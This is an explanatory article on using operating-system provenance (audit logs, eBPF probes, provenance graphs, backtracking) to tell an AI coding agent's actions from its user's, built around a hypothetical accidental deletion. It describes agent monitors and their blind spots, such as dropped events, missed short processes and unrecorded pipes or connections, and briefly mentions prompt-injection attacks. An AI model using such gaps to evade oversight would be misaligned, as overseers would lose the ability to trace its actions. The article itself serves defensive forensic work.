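# Attributing actions to an AI agent or its human user through system provenance

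## The question and what an operating system records

System provenance is an operating-system-level record of which running programs affected which files, other programs and network connections. It can be drawn as a provenance graph, in which the nodes are programs, files and connections, and timestamped arrows between them stand for "started", "read", "wrote" and "connected". Security researchers have built such graphs for about two decades to trace break-ins. The graphs might also help show whether an AI agent or its user took an action. An agent is software in which a language model picks actions and a program on someone's computer carries them out. It usually runs under that person's own account, so the machine's ordinary logs record the actions of both under the same account. Whether provenance can tell them apart depends on what "who did it" means.

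### Dana and the archive

A hypothetical developer, Dana, asks a coding agent one morning to "tidy the build scripts". The agent edits a few files and writes a new script, clean.sh, meant to delete leftover files before each build. Dana then closes the agent. Hours later, Dana types "make release", the usual command for preparing a version to ship. Make is a program that runs a list of build steps, one of which now runs clean.sh. The script's deletion pattern is too broad, so it also deletes an archive of customer data.

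The *executing process* is the running program whose request to the operating system produced the effect. Here it was rm, the standard deletion command. The shell, the program that reads what Dana types, had started make, which started the script, which started rm. The agent was not running at the time.

The *initiating actor* is the person, or the agent's loop, whose step set the executing process going. That was Dana, by typing two words.

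The *instructing party* is whoever made the request that the action carried out. Dana had asked for tidier scripts and later for a release, but nobody had asked for this deletion. The entry is therefore "nobody identifiable", even though the script exists only because of what Dana said in the morning.

The answers differ for the writing of clean.sh, which the agent program executed, the agent's loop initiated, and Dana instructed in a loose sense. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) includes a scale of how directly a user instructed an action, developed after a forensic study of the open-source assistant OpenClaw. The scale runs from direct instruction, through the agent's reading of an ambiguous instruction, to action the agent began on its own, with a separate label for actions that can't be placed. Dana's instruction, "Tidy the build scripts",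 is plainly ambiguous.

The answer to one of these questions can change without changing the others. Suppose a file in Dana's project had contained planted text telling the agent to make the script delete archives, an attack known as prompt injection. The executing process and the initiating actor of the deletion would be the same, but the instructing party would be whoever planted the text. If the agent had instead run "make release" itself to check its work, rm would still have performed the deletion, but the agent would be the initiating actor. Gruber and Hilgert contrast what the agent did with what the user "requested, knew, or intended", which goes beyond any of these questions. For example, a log might show that Dana's editor opened clean.sh before the release, but it could not show that Dana read it.

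### What the machine writes down

A process is a running program. Linux gives each process a number and keeps the number of its parent, the process that created it. The chain of parents above a process is its *process lineage*. A process must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, use the network, start a program or delete something. This request is a *system call*. When deciding whether to allow it, the kernel checks the process's user ID, a number that identifies an account. A child process starts with copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*.

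A log is a stored list of such events. SUSE's *Understanding Linux audit* says the Linux audit system is meant to determine whether security policy has been violated "and by whom". Red Hat's *Auditing the system* explains that an administrator can configure the system to write an entry every time a program makes a particular system call. Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* breaks down the entry for one attempt to read a protected file. The entry consists of four linked records, and the main record alone has about two dozen fields. Nine of those fields hold a user or group ID, but there is no field for identifying an agent.

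Suppose Dana's administrator had set rules broad enough to catch everything of interest. Trimmed to one line per event, with readable times, the (invented) log would look something like this:

```
09:14:07 openat   ppid=3977 pid=4102 auid=1000 uid=1000 tty=pts0 comm="agent" build/clean.sh
09:14:09 fchmodat ppid=4188 pid=4189 auid=1000 uid=1000 tty=pts0 comm="chmod" build/clean.sh
14:52:31 execve   ppid=3977 pid=6310 auid=1000 uid=1000 tty=pts0 comm="make"  /usr/bin/make
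14:52:33 unlinkat ppid=6311 pid=6312 auid=1000 uid=1000 tty=pts0 comm="rm"    /srv/customers.tar
```

In the morning, the agent program opens clean.sh for writing, then runs a command that makes the script executable. Dana's release and the deletion follow in the afternoon. All four lines show Dana's user ID, 1000. The auid field holds the login ID, which the system assigns when a person logs in. Red Hat notes that every later process inherits this ID, even after a switch to another account. This helps attribute actions to the person who logged in, but an agent that switched accounts partway through would still have Dana's login ID.

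The terminal field doesn't help either, since a child process normally stays in its parent's terminal session. But the parent numbers differ. The parent of make is 3977, Dana's shell, while the parent of chmod is 4188, a second shell that the agent program started. So only the agent's command has the agent among its ancestors. However, the agent program is itself a child of 3977, because Dana started it by typing its name. Tracing the parents back far enough leads from all four lines to Dana's shell, so an investigator has to know which process was the agent in order to stop at it. The example labels that process "agent", but a program that runs on a general-purpose runtime, as OpenClaw does on Node.js, may show up under the runtime's name.

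The agent is connected to rm through a file. The agent wrote clean.sh in the morning, and a shell read it in the afternoon. Even a complete list of the agent's processes would not show this connection, because rm's ancestors are the script, make and Dana's shell. An ordinary log records the write and the read hours apart, with many other events in between, while a provenance graph links them in a path from the agent to rm.

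### What the agent program adds

No language model appears in the four lines. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, define an agent by what it needs to work: access to a model, a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and tools such as a shell or the file system. The software that runs this loop on Dana's machine is the *agent program*. The model often runs on a company's servers. It returns a *tool call*, a structured request to do something such as run a command, and the agent program carries it out and sends back the result.

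One sentence from a user can set off a long chain of tool calls. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives the example "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each tool call produces its own system calls, sometimes a great many. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded an average of about 3,500 kernel-level events per agent session while monitoring only 15 kinds of event.

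The agent program usually keeps its own log, the *transcript*. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the stream of messages behind the transcript, which typically includes the user's words, the tool calls and their results. Claude Code saves its transcript as a plain text file in the user's home directory. Dana's request that morning appears only in the transcript, while the system calls appear only in the audit log. Both records are on a machine where the agent has Dana's permissions.

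### Why the two share an identity

When Dana types the agent's name, the shell creates a child process that automatically inherits Dana's IDs and the access they grant. Anything the agent starts inherits them too. According to Claude Code's guide, the agent can run any command the user could. The program may ask for approval first, depending on its settings. But an approved command can still write anywhere the user's account can, according to Anthropic's security documentation, and someone has to turn on the option to confine commands at the operating-system level. King and colleagues describe the authority of modern agents generally as equivalent to a full user shell.

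There are decent reasons for the agent to share Dana's account. It needs her source files, her keys to the code-hosting service and her settings for the build tools. It could have a separate account, but somebody would have to grant it access to each of these. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for running scientific computations with the help of agents, where every process in a user's workspace, including agents, must run under that user's ID and hold that user's access token. The platform has no service accounts or shared credentials. An agent therefore can't do anything its user couldn't, and a person is answerable for every job on the cluster. However, the scheduler and the audit trail treat a job submitted by an agent as submitted by the user, so they can't show which of the two launched it.

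Operating systems offer no ready-made alternative, because their permission systems have no entry for "an agent acting for Dana". Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, looked in widely used agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks. They found 11 more or less intact and 65 missing. None of the mechanisms for identity and privilege were intact. The agent has no principal of its own, meaning no identity to which a system could grant or refuse anything. Most of these findings come from reading documentation and source code, and experiments tested 25 of the mechanisms. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, attribute the gap to the process itself, which represents a running program and the resources it uses but cannot represent intent or delegation. Their paper is a design proposal without measurements, but the manual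 pages support this point.

For most of computing's history, the omission did little harm. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that older software takes button clicks, menu choices and form submissions, which give "a clear, auditable grant of intent", whereas agents interpret loose requests in text, images or documents. Dana's case suggests that this contrast is slightly overstated. "Make release" is a structured command, but it still set off a deletion that Dana had not thought of, because the agent had changed what the command did.

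### What more logging of the same kind would miss

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that even a detailed log can be insufficient for one version of the problem, which is to determine the delegation under which each recorded event took place. A delegation is a grant of authority from a user to an agent. Let *E* be the set of events, *D* the set of delegations, and *R* ⊆ *D* × *E* the relation that pairs each event with its delegation. The log holds the events, their attributes (actor, action, resource, outcome) and the causal links between them. If none of those attributes encodes the delegation, two different relations *R* and *R*′ are compatible with the same log, and it is impossible to determine from that log which one is correct.

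Their own example, with six events across three office tools, doesn't quite work because the two assignments they offer pick out the same three events, but any other split would do. Suppose Dana had made two requests that morning, to tidy the scripts and to free some disk space, and the agent had then taken ten actions. If each action belongs to one request, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways to assign them, and the log looks the same under all of them.

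The proof depends almost entirely on its premise, as Mishra and Sharad's remedy shows. They propose attaching an identifier for the delegation to each action when it happens. The result therefore shows designers what to add and does not make attribution hopeless. However, the identifier would not establish who gave the instruction. An action that follows planted text still runs under Dana's delegation, and Mishra and Sharad state explicitly that their scheme attributes such actions to the delegation and does not address intent.

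Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) meet the same limit in their work on defence, *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*. They studied attacks in which planted text leads an agent to corrupt its own memory, instructions or settings, which are files the agent may also have good reason to edit. On their Linux test system they could observe each change and trace it to a process, but they had trouble telling malicious changes from legitimate ones. Suppose π(*x*) is what a monitor receives about an operation *x* (the account, the file, the kind of operation and a little metadata). For some attacker-induced operation *a* there is a legitimate operation *l* with π(*a*) = π(*l*), so a rule that uses only π must treat the two alike. Chen and colleagues conclude that the operating system observes enough but lacks the context of the decision.

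### A technique built for intruders

Researchers developed provenance graphs to separate an intruder's activity from legitimate activity, and they still evaluate them on that task. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), for example, presents ANCHOR, a system that uses a language model to investigate provenance records. In one case study, the records cover a staged attack on two machines in May 2019. The attackers entered through a backdoor in the web server nginx, ran commands such as "hostname" and "whoami", and stole the file that lists the machine's accounts. ANCHOR recovered 13 of the 15 known traces of the attack and assigned 10 of them to the correct stage.

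A detector can flag a web server that runs "whoami" because that is unusual behavior for a web server. The command is ordinary for both Dana and Dana's agent. Both are allowed in the build directory and use the same tools there, and neither was attacking anything on the day of the deletion. Someone investigating the lost archive has to identify the right actor for each event from a record that may contain nothing suspicious.

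Part of that task becomes easy if somebody isolates the agent beforehand. King and colleagues ran each agent session in its own container, a sealed-off environment with its own process numbering, and attached one tracer to the first process inside. In a check on 30 sessions, run three at a time, they recorded 8,240 events and found none in the wrong session's log. They leave to future work agents that run as bare processes on a shared machine, agents already running when the tracing starts, and agents built into code editors or desktop applications. Dana's agent was started by name at an ordinary prompt, outside any such container. Dana was also typing commands of her own, which no human user did in the containers.

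## Capturing system events and what it costs

Without a container around Dana's agent, a collector on her laptop must record either the whole machine or only the agent program and everything it starts. The second option produces far less data, but the record would end in the morning and leave out the deletion.

Either way, during bursts a program can make system calls much faster than the collector can write descriptions of them to disk. The collector then has to slow the program down, drop events, or do both. An overhead figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the same test also counted dropped events.

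### The Linux audit service

*Ellipsis* (2022), a paper on auditing for systems with strict timing requirements, describes how the audit service handles a system call. The kernel compares the call with the administrator's rules. If a rule matches, the kernel writes a record to a buffer in memory and lets the program continue. Two background programs later move the records to disk. If records arrive faster than these programs can move them, the buffer overflows and events are lost. According to *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023), the service has a single buffer and a single thread for the whole machine, and it is designed to prioritize the speed of the machine's other work.

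The records hold the fields in Dana's log, but not the data a program reads or writes. The overhead comes from composing a long record for each call and from processor cores competing for the one buffer.

*eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) measured how much logging system calls slows programs on a two-core laptop processor. The tests logged 80 kinds of system call and used two simple workloads, chosen because the number of calls each would make could be known in advance. Postmark imitates a mail server that creates and deletes many files, and shbm is a script that runs the echo command repeatedly. The audit service recorded every call, but shbm took about five times as long as usual and postmark about eight times.

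*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for SPADE, a system that builds provenance graphs from audit records. SPADE added only 13.4% to the processor time of a workload that also ran echo repeatedly, but it lost between 91% and 99% of events across the workloads tested. Settings may explain much of the difference, since Sekar and colleagues tried every relevant option and kept the fastest, whereas Houssel and colleagues left each system at its defaults. An administrator who checked only whether SPADE slowed the machine would not notice that most events were missing.

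### Hooks for security modules

Linux 6.14 has 265 checkpoints, or hooks, where a security module can allow or refuse an operation. The research systems Hi-Fi (2012), Linux Provenance Modules (2015) and CamFlow (2017) record provenance at these hooks. By the time a hook runs, the kernel has copied the program's request into its own memory, so the program can no longer change a file name between the recording and the operation. The hooks also cover the creation of objects inside the kernel, which a list of system calls shows only indirectly.

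Houssel and colleagues cite an analysis of Linux 4.3 that found no hook on some paths that data can take, including certain uses of pipes and shared memory. Kernel developers have since added some of the missing hooks. Because one hook can serve several system calls, a record made there may not show which call the program used.

The bigger obstacle for most users is installation. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* reports that Hi-Fi and CamFlow give a more complete picture than the audit service but require extensive changes to the kernel, which cloud providers often forbid. Sekar and colleagues did not test Hi-Fi or Linux Provenance Modules because both run only on kernels more than ten years old.

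CamFlow does run on newer kernels, and tests of it show why overhead and event loss should be considered together. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017), which introduced CamFlow, reported a low impact on performance. Sekar and colleagues measured roughly the same overhead with postmark running at full speed, but CamFlow dropped about two thirds of the file events they counted. The program that writes CamFlow's log had reached 100% processor use, and it kept up only after they inserted enough pauses to make shbm run 8 times slower and postmark 16 times slower. When Houssel and colleagues tested CamFlow, its overhead was 45% on a file workload and 55% on a network workload, and it lost about 95% of the events in each. It lost no events in the process workload.

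### eBPF probes

eBPF is a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel at chosen points. Before the kernel loads such a program, or probe, it checks that the probe will finish and will not corrupt memory. A collector can therefore add probes to an unmodified kernel. They can attach to system calls, to internal kernel functions or to the security hooks, and the collector's blind spots depend on which of these it uses.

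A probe at the start of a system call records only an attempt. The kernel may refuse the request, so the collector needs a second probe at the end to learn the outcome. Without it, a graph could show Dana's agent deleting a file when the kernel had blocked the deletion. A probe on a security hook can avoid the need for a second probe if it runs after all other security modules, because it then runs only when they have allowed the operation. When Houssel and colleagues recorded file creation this way, the probe added 7.27% to processor time. The fastest alternative at the same point in the kernel, with probes at both start and end, added 10.01%. For process creation, the figures were 1.13% and 2.04%. Each test recorded only one kind of event, so a full collector would add more processor time.

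They also ran two copies of each workload in separate containers and kept the events of only one. In the process workload, the overhead was 0.45% when the kernel ran the probe only for the chosen container, 0.85% when the probe ran for both and discarded the unwanted events itself, and 1.66% when a program outside the kernel discarded them. A monitor that records everything can thus have several times the overhead of one that follows a single agent, but the single-agent monitor achieves this saving by leaving out the user's actions.

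Sekar and colleagues designed eAudit to record every process without losing events. It uses probes on system calls, because distributions such as Ubuntu do not enable probes on security hooks by default. Part of its speed comes from compact records, which average 17 bytes, compared with 175 for the popular monitoring tool Sysdig and 850 for the audit service. The rest comes largely from batching. Let *t*<sub>q</sub> be the time it takes to put a message into the shared buffer and *t*<sub>s</sub> the time it takes to wake the program that writes to disk. If each message holds *p* system calls, and the program wakes once every *w* messages, the handling time per call is

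*t*<sub>q</sub>/*p* + *t*<sub>s</sub>/(*wp*).

On a 12-core machine, *t*<sub>q</sub> was about 0.8 microseconds and *t*<sub>s</sub> about 2.9. Sending each call separately would take 3.7 microseconds, which limits the collector to a few hundred thousand calls a second. With eAudit's settings of *p* = 100 and *w* = 8, the handling time falls to about 0.01 microseconds. But up to (*N* + *w*)*p* events can then be waiting in memory, where *N* is the number of cores, and a crash would lose them. On this machine, that is 2,000 events. eAudit limits the damage by sending the most important calls, such as those that start a program, immediately.

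eAudit lost no events in seven workloads on up to 12 cores, including one that made about 17 million calls a second. Its overhead depends on the measure. Compared with the processor time of the workload, eAudit itself used 3.1% on average, and between 4% and 5% on postmark and shbm in a direct comparison with older systems. But the workloads took about 18% longer to finish, or 5.8% longer without three that Sekar and colleagues had included to push the machine to its limit. The 18% and 5.8% are closer to what Dana would notice.

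Houssel and colleagues confirmed that eAudit loses no events, with overheads of 5.9% on network activity and 12% on files. They point out that it records only a stream of events, so the graph has to be built later. That is a small drawback for an investigation after the fact, when the graph can be built if it is needed. The four systems that built graphs while recording lost 90% or more of events in most workloads. A more relevant limit for agents is that eAudit keeps at most 32 arguments and environment variables per command, and commands written by a model can be long.

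### Tracing and polling

Some collectors work from outside the kernel. The Linux tool strace attaches to a process and can follow its children, using a facility called ptrace that pauses the process at each system call. Switching back and forth between the process and strace makes this slow, but strace is still useful where nobody can install a kernel-level collector, such as inside a rented container. A process can have only one such tracer at a time, so Dana could not run an ordinary debugger on a program that strace was already following.

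*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes an agent monitor that can use strace on Linux. In this mode, it ties file and network activity to particular processes, but only within the traced process tree. It records that a process opened a file and whether the process requested read or write access, but not what data was then read or written. The paper gives no controlled overhead figure for this mode.

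ExecWeave's other collector also works on macOS and Windows. At regular intervals it lists the running processes and open connections, and it separately receives notices of file changes. The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) notes that Windows has a built-in source of system events, Event Tracing for Windows. However, a collector that uses it needs separate code for each operating system. The portable design has a serious drawback for attribution because its file notices do not identify the process that made the change. It could record that the customer archive had disappeared, but not that rm had deleted it.

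Polling also misses processes that start and finish between two polls. Wong and Chen measured how often this happens by launching short-lived processes at random moments and keeping an independent record of each. They repeated each combination of lifetime and polling interval 30 times. The last column below gives a simple prediction of the chance of catching a process, which is its lifetime divided by the polling interval, up to 100%.

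| Requested lifetime | Measured lifetime (median) | Polling interval | Processes seen | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 (60%) | 82% |
| 25 ms | 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 of 30 (57%) | 72% |
| 50 ms | 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 (70%) | 61% |
| 250 ms | 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 (43%) | 53% |
| 500 ms | 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 (100%) | 100% |
| 5 ms | 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 (0%) | 3% |

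The prediction is roughly right, though too optimistic at the shortest intervals. Wong and Chen note that scheduling delays can make the gap between checks longer than the configured interval, and the measured lifetime includes some time when the process may not have been visible. Many of an agent's actions are short commands such as rm. An rm command that takes 5 ms would have about a 1% chance of appearing in a list made every half second.

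### Why missing events matter more for attribution

A developer can usually rerun a failed build with more logging to see why it failed, but no one can rerun the archive's deletion to find out who was responsible. Worse, missing events can change who appears responsible. If the collector drops the two morning events in Dana's log, in which the agent writes clean.sh and makes it executable, the remaining release and deletion look like a complete account in which Dana acted alone.

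Even low loss rates add up along a path. The path from the agent to the archive has four links: the agent wrote the script, a shell read it, the shell started rm, and rm deleted the archive. If each link had an independent 10% chance of going missing, the full path would remain intact 66% of the time. With a 90% chance, it would remain intact 0.01% of the time. Real losses come in bursts, so these numbers are only illustrative.

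The bursts may also skew attribution toward the user. Collectors lose the most events when the machine is busiest, and an agent running tests in parallel keeps a machine busier than a person typing does. The agent's events could therefore go missing more often than the user's. The tests above counted losses per workload rather than per actor, so they can't show whether this happens.

Wong and Chen demonstrate a related error. ExecWeave can match a command in the agent's transcript to a process on the machine, but it doesn't pick one when several processes fit. When they removed the correct process from the data and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong one, because the missing event made an uncertain match look certain. Wong and Chen argue that such a mistake can do more harm than reporting "unknown", since it can blame one agent for what another did.

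The problem also affects systems designed to preserve logs after an intruder takes over the operating system. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that slow logging left the vast majority of attack events unrecorded in the systems they examined.

### Monitors built for agents

Three recent monitors come with overhead figures, and these range from almost nothing to a fivefold slowdown.

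Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, used eBPF probes to record the system activity of an agent and its descendants, together with the agent's decrypted messages to the model. They timed Anthropic's Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs each with and without the monitor. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, used eBPF to record how an agent's influence passes through processes and files. Their timing test used no model. A script repeated one sequence 1,000 times, in which it started a process, ran a command, and read, wrote and renamed a file. They compared two ways of storing the monitor's data on two types of processor. Wong and Chen timed ExecWeave's portable collector on batches of file operations and child processes, also without a model, and checked that the monitored and unmonitored runs did identical work.

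| Monitor | Workload | Time without monitor | Overhead | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 3.4% | 3 |
| AgentSight | Writing code | 22.54 s | 4.9% | 3 |
| AgentSight | Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 0.4% | 3 |
| Agent-Warden | Process and file cycle, x86-64 | 1.57 s | 0.2% or 1.1% | 90 |
| Agent-Warden | Process and file cycle, ARM64 | 8.30 s | 3.5% | 90 |
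| ExecWeave | 64 file operations | 0.09 s | 408.8% | 30 |
| ExecWeave | 4,000 file operations | 1.29 s | 85.2% | 30 |
| ExecWeave | 20,000 file operations | 4.12 s | 62.3% | 10 |

AgentSight's average overhead is 2.9%, and the ExecWeave figures are medians. Much of the difference between their percentages comes from the running times in the third column. AgentSight and ExecWeave both added 1.1 seconds, AgentSight to the code-writing task and ExecWeave to its middle workload. That is an increase of 4.9% for AgentSight and about 85% for ExecWeave, because an agent writing code spends much of its time waiting for the model, whereas ExecWeave's test program never waits for one.

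ExecWeave's smallest workload exaggerates the effect further because the timing includes starting and stopping the collector, which takes longer than the work itself. Comparing the middle workload with the largest removes most of this fixed time. Between the two, the unmonitored time grows by 2.8 seconds and the time added by monitoring grows by about 1.5 seconds, so monitoring adds roughly 50% to the running time of sustained file work. Wong and Chen say that nobody should describe the collector as low-overhead.

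Zheng and colleagues report no spread for AgentSight's three runs, and a model's response time can easily vary by more than a second from one run to the next. The compilation presumably made many more system calls than the code-writing task, yet its overhead was the lowest of the three tasks. The results are good evidence that a developer would hardly notice the monitor, but they don't reliably show how much overhead recording an event adds.

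Agent-Warden's test is better suited to that purpose because it has 90 rounds and doesn't involve a model. On the x86-64 machine, the results varied between rounds by more than the average overhead, while on the slower ARM64 machine the overhead stayed close to 3.5%. Cui and colleagues list several things the monitor does not yet cover, including memory-mapped files, pipes, network connections and io_uring, a newer Linux interface for file operations. If an agent uploaded Dana's archive instead of deleting it, Agent-Warden could record that the file was read but not the connection used to send it.

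Neither AgentSight's paper nor Agent-Warden's gives a rate of event loss, and after CamFlow, a low overhead figure is incomplete without one. Agent-Warden did reconstruct the expected chain of events in all 30 runs of each configuration, but those runs used a short, planned scenario.

### A day's storage on one laptop

The eAudit paper contains enough figures for an estimate. In a three-minute run of postmark the audit service wrote 26 GB. At 850 bytes a record, that is about 31 million records, or 170,000 a second. Sekar and colleagues assume that an average machine works at a tenth of the benchmark's rate, which would be 17,000 events a second. Over an eight-hour day, Dana's laptop would produce about 490 million events. They would take up

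- 416 GB in the audit service's format (850 bytes each),
- 86 GB in Sysdig's (175 bytes), and
- 8.3 GB in eAudit's (17 bytes).

This is a heavy day for a laptop, equivalent to compiling the Linux kernel 18 times at 27 million calls each. But the lowest figure is in line with other reports. Li and colleagues write in their survey that one machine can easily produce more than 1 GB a day, and they cite an estimate of 70 petabytes a year for a bank with 20,000 machines, or 9.6 GB per machine per day. Ordinary compression shrinks eAudit's logs to about a third, so a year of 250 such working days would need about 700 GB. Keeping logs that long matters if nobody notices the missing archive for months.

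Recording only the agent takes very little space by comparison. King and colleagues recorded an average of about 3,500 events per session, from a short list of event types. At that rate, fifty sessions a day would produce 175,000 events, which would take up 150 MB even in the audit service's format. Storage is therefore a problem mainly when the collector also records the user.

### What log reduction discards

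Compression with a tool such as gzip loses nothing, but an investigator has to unpack the log before searching it. Log reduction permanently deletes events, and its methods differ in what they are guaranteed to keep.

The most cautious method in the survey, causality-preserving reduction, removes repeated reads or writes between the same process and file when nothing happens in between that could change their effect. If the agent saves clean.sh five times before any other program reads it, the log needs only one of those writes to connect the agent to the script. According to Sekar and colleagues, this roughly halves a log. A later method keeps only what an investigator needs to trace causes backward and effects forward, which reduces the log to about a quarter of that size. If both ratios held for Dana's laptop, 8.3 GB would shrink to about 1 GB.

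Other methods remove nodes from the graph. One deletes temporary files that only one process used. Another merges each group of files that programs always load together at startup into one node. According to Sekar and colleagues, deleting temporary files only modestly shrinks logs that treat each process as a single unit, while merging startup files shrinks logs considerably for some workloads and only a little for others. Deleting temporary files would not remove a script that an agent writes and a shell then runs, because two processes used it.

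All of these keep the paths in the graph but lose detail about how often events happened and, in some cases, when. That detail may help distinguish a person's activity from an agent's. The loss could be more serious where the agent is part of a code editor, since the same process then saves files for both. If Dana saved a file and the agent saved it again before anything read it, causality-preserving reduction could treat the second save as a repeat. The graph would still show that the editor wrote the file, but it would be missing one of the two actors' saves.

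More aggressive methods discard events that look harmless. Sekar and colleagues describe one that deletes benign events unless they have a causal link to a suspicious one, and warn that misclassification can remove steps of an attack. In the case of Dana's archive, the method could fail even if it classified every event correctly. The agent edited a script, Dana built a release, and rm deleted a file that Dana's account was allowed to delete. If none of these events raised an alert, the method could delete the whole sequence before anyone asked who was responsible.

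## Tracing an effect back to its cause

If the collector on Dana's laptop dropped no events, an investigator has one known effect, the missing archive, and hundreds of millions of events from a single day. The standard algorithm for tracing an effect back to its cause dates from 2003 and needs a stricter definition of the provenance graph than "programs, files and arrows".

### The graph

In their survey, Li and colleagues write an event as (*u*, *v*, *t*, *o*), meaning that subject *u* performed operation *o* on object *v* at time *t*. The graph consists of all subjects, objects and events. An event (*u*<sub>2</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>) depends on another event (*u*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>1</sub>) if *v*<sub>1</sub> = *u*<sub>2</sub> and *t*<sub>1</sub> < *t*<sub>2</sub>.

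Taken literally, this definition misses Dana's case. The agent wrote clean.sh, so *v*<sub>1</sub> is clean.sh. A shell later read the file, so *u*<sub>2</sub> is the shell, and the two don't match. The solution is to draw each arrow in the direction of influence: from process to file for a write, from file to process for a read, and from parent to child when one process starts another. The possible causes of an effect on *x* at time *T* are then all the nodes from which a path of arrows leads to *x*, with times

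*t*<sub>1</sub> < *t*<sub>2</sub> < … < *t*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ *T*.

*Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (Han, Pasquier and Seltzer, 2018) describes provenance graphs as acyclic, which means that no path leads back to its own start. But a process that reads a file and then writes to it forms a loop, unless the graph gives each node a new version whenever something changes it. Han and colleagues warn that different capture systems produce different kinds of graph, and that an analysis is correct only if it assumes the right kind.

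### Backward from the missing archive

The 2003 algorithm comes from a tool called BackTracker. It works as follows:

1. Put the known effect in the graph, with a time limit after which no event could have contributed to it.
2. Read the log from the newest event to the oldest.
3. For each event in which *a* influenced *b*, check whether *b* is already in the graph and the event happened within *b*'s time limit. If not, skip the event.
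4. Otherwise, add an arrow from *a* to *b*. If *a* is new to the graph, add it too, with the time of this event as its limit.
5. Continue to the start of the log.

The time limits enforce the rule that only earlier events can be causes. Since the algorithm reads backward, the first arrow it finds leading out of *a* is the latest one that matters, so it never has to revise *a*'s limit. An event that lasts for a while, such as two processes sharing memory, counts if it began before *b*'s limit.

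The table below shows the algorithm running on a longer version of Dana's log, in which she also repairs the script after noticing the loss. The trace starts from the archive, which is missing at 15:30. Events in the same second appear in the log's order.

| Time | Event | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| 15:20:05 | Dana's editor writes clean.sh | Skips it: clean.sh is not in the graph yet |
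| 14:52:33 | rm deletes the archive | Adds rm |
| 14:52:33 | The script's shell starts rm | Adds the script's shell |
| 14:52:32 | The script's shell reads clean.sh | Adds clean.sh, with limit 14:52:32 |
| 14:52:32 | make starts the script's shell | Adds make |
| 14:52:31 | Dana's shell starts make | Adds Dana's shell |
| 11:05:10 | Dana's editor writes notes.txt | Skips it: notes.txt is not in the graph |
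| 09:14:09 | chmod makes clean.sh executable | Adds chmod |
| 09:14:09 | The agent's shell starts chmod | Adds the agent's shell |
| 09:14:08 | The agent starts its shell | Adds the agent |
| 09:14:07 | The agent writes clean.sh | Adds an arrow from the agent to clean.sh |
| 09:12:40 | Dana's shell starts the agent | Adds an arrow from Dana's shell to the agent |

The result has nine nodes and ten arrows. The trace reaches Dana's shell through make and the agent through clean.sh. It then reaches Dana's shell again, because Dana started the agent. The trace excludes her repair at 15:20, even though the repair changed the file that caused the problem.

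The graph contains both the executing process (rm) and the lineage that points to Dana as the initiating actor. But the algorithm treats all ten arrows alike. It returns both Dana and the agent, and the investigator must decide what each contributed.

BackTracker's developers met a similar case in their first tests, on a decoy machine left open to attack. In March 2003, an intruder planted a program on it. One of the developers found the program and ran it out of curiosity, and running it replaced the machine's login program. The legitimate user had executed what the intruder had written, much as Dana's release executed what the agent had written. Starting from the altered login program, BackTracker traced the planted file back to the web server through which the intruder had entered. It cut a log of 1.2 million events to 9,825, and filters reduced these to 28.

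Much of the clutter that the filters removed came from the developer's own login sessions. These sessions were linked to the intruder's activity through files that every session reads and writes, such as the shell's command history, so the filters ignored those files. An agent and its user are likely to share many more files than an intruder and an administrator do, and some of those links will be real. If Dana used the arrow key to recall one of the agent's commands from the history, a filter of this kind would hide where the command came from.

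### Forward from the script

Forward tracking reads the same log in the opposite direction, from the oldest event to the newest. It starts from an object at a given time and adds whatever the objects already in the graph could have influenced afterward. King, Mao and colleagues, in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*, extended BackTracker in this way to find out what else an intruder had affected. From clean.sh at 09:14:07, forward tracking reaches the script's shell, rm and the archive, along with anything else the script deleted, which helps show whether Dana lost anything besides the archive.

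They also traced effects between machines by matching each network packet sent with the same packet received. In one test, a worm spread among four web servers that were busy with other traffic. They traced the worm from an alert on one server back to the server where it had entered, and then forward to the other two. The method needs logs from every machine involved, so a trace of Dana's agent would stop at the connection to the model provider, whose logs she doesn't have.

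### Possible influence

An arrow in the graph means that influence was possible. Li and colleagues point out that two events can satisfy the definition of dependency without any data or control passing between them. For example, if the script's shell read a settings file in Dana's home directory and ignored its contents, the file would still appear in the trace.

Even real influence varies in strength. Writing a program that someone else later runs gives the writer a great deal of control over the result, while creating a file in a shared folder gives very little, although the new name may affect another program that lists the folder. BackTracker mainly tracks the stronger kinds of influence. If it counted directory listings, it would treat any process that listed the shared temporary folder as dependent on every process that had ever created a file there.

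Something can have a real and strong influence on an effect without being responsible for it. The rm command could not have run without the system's standard code library, but nobody would blame the library for the deletion.

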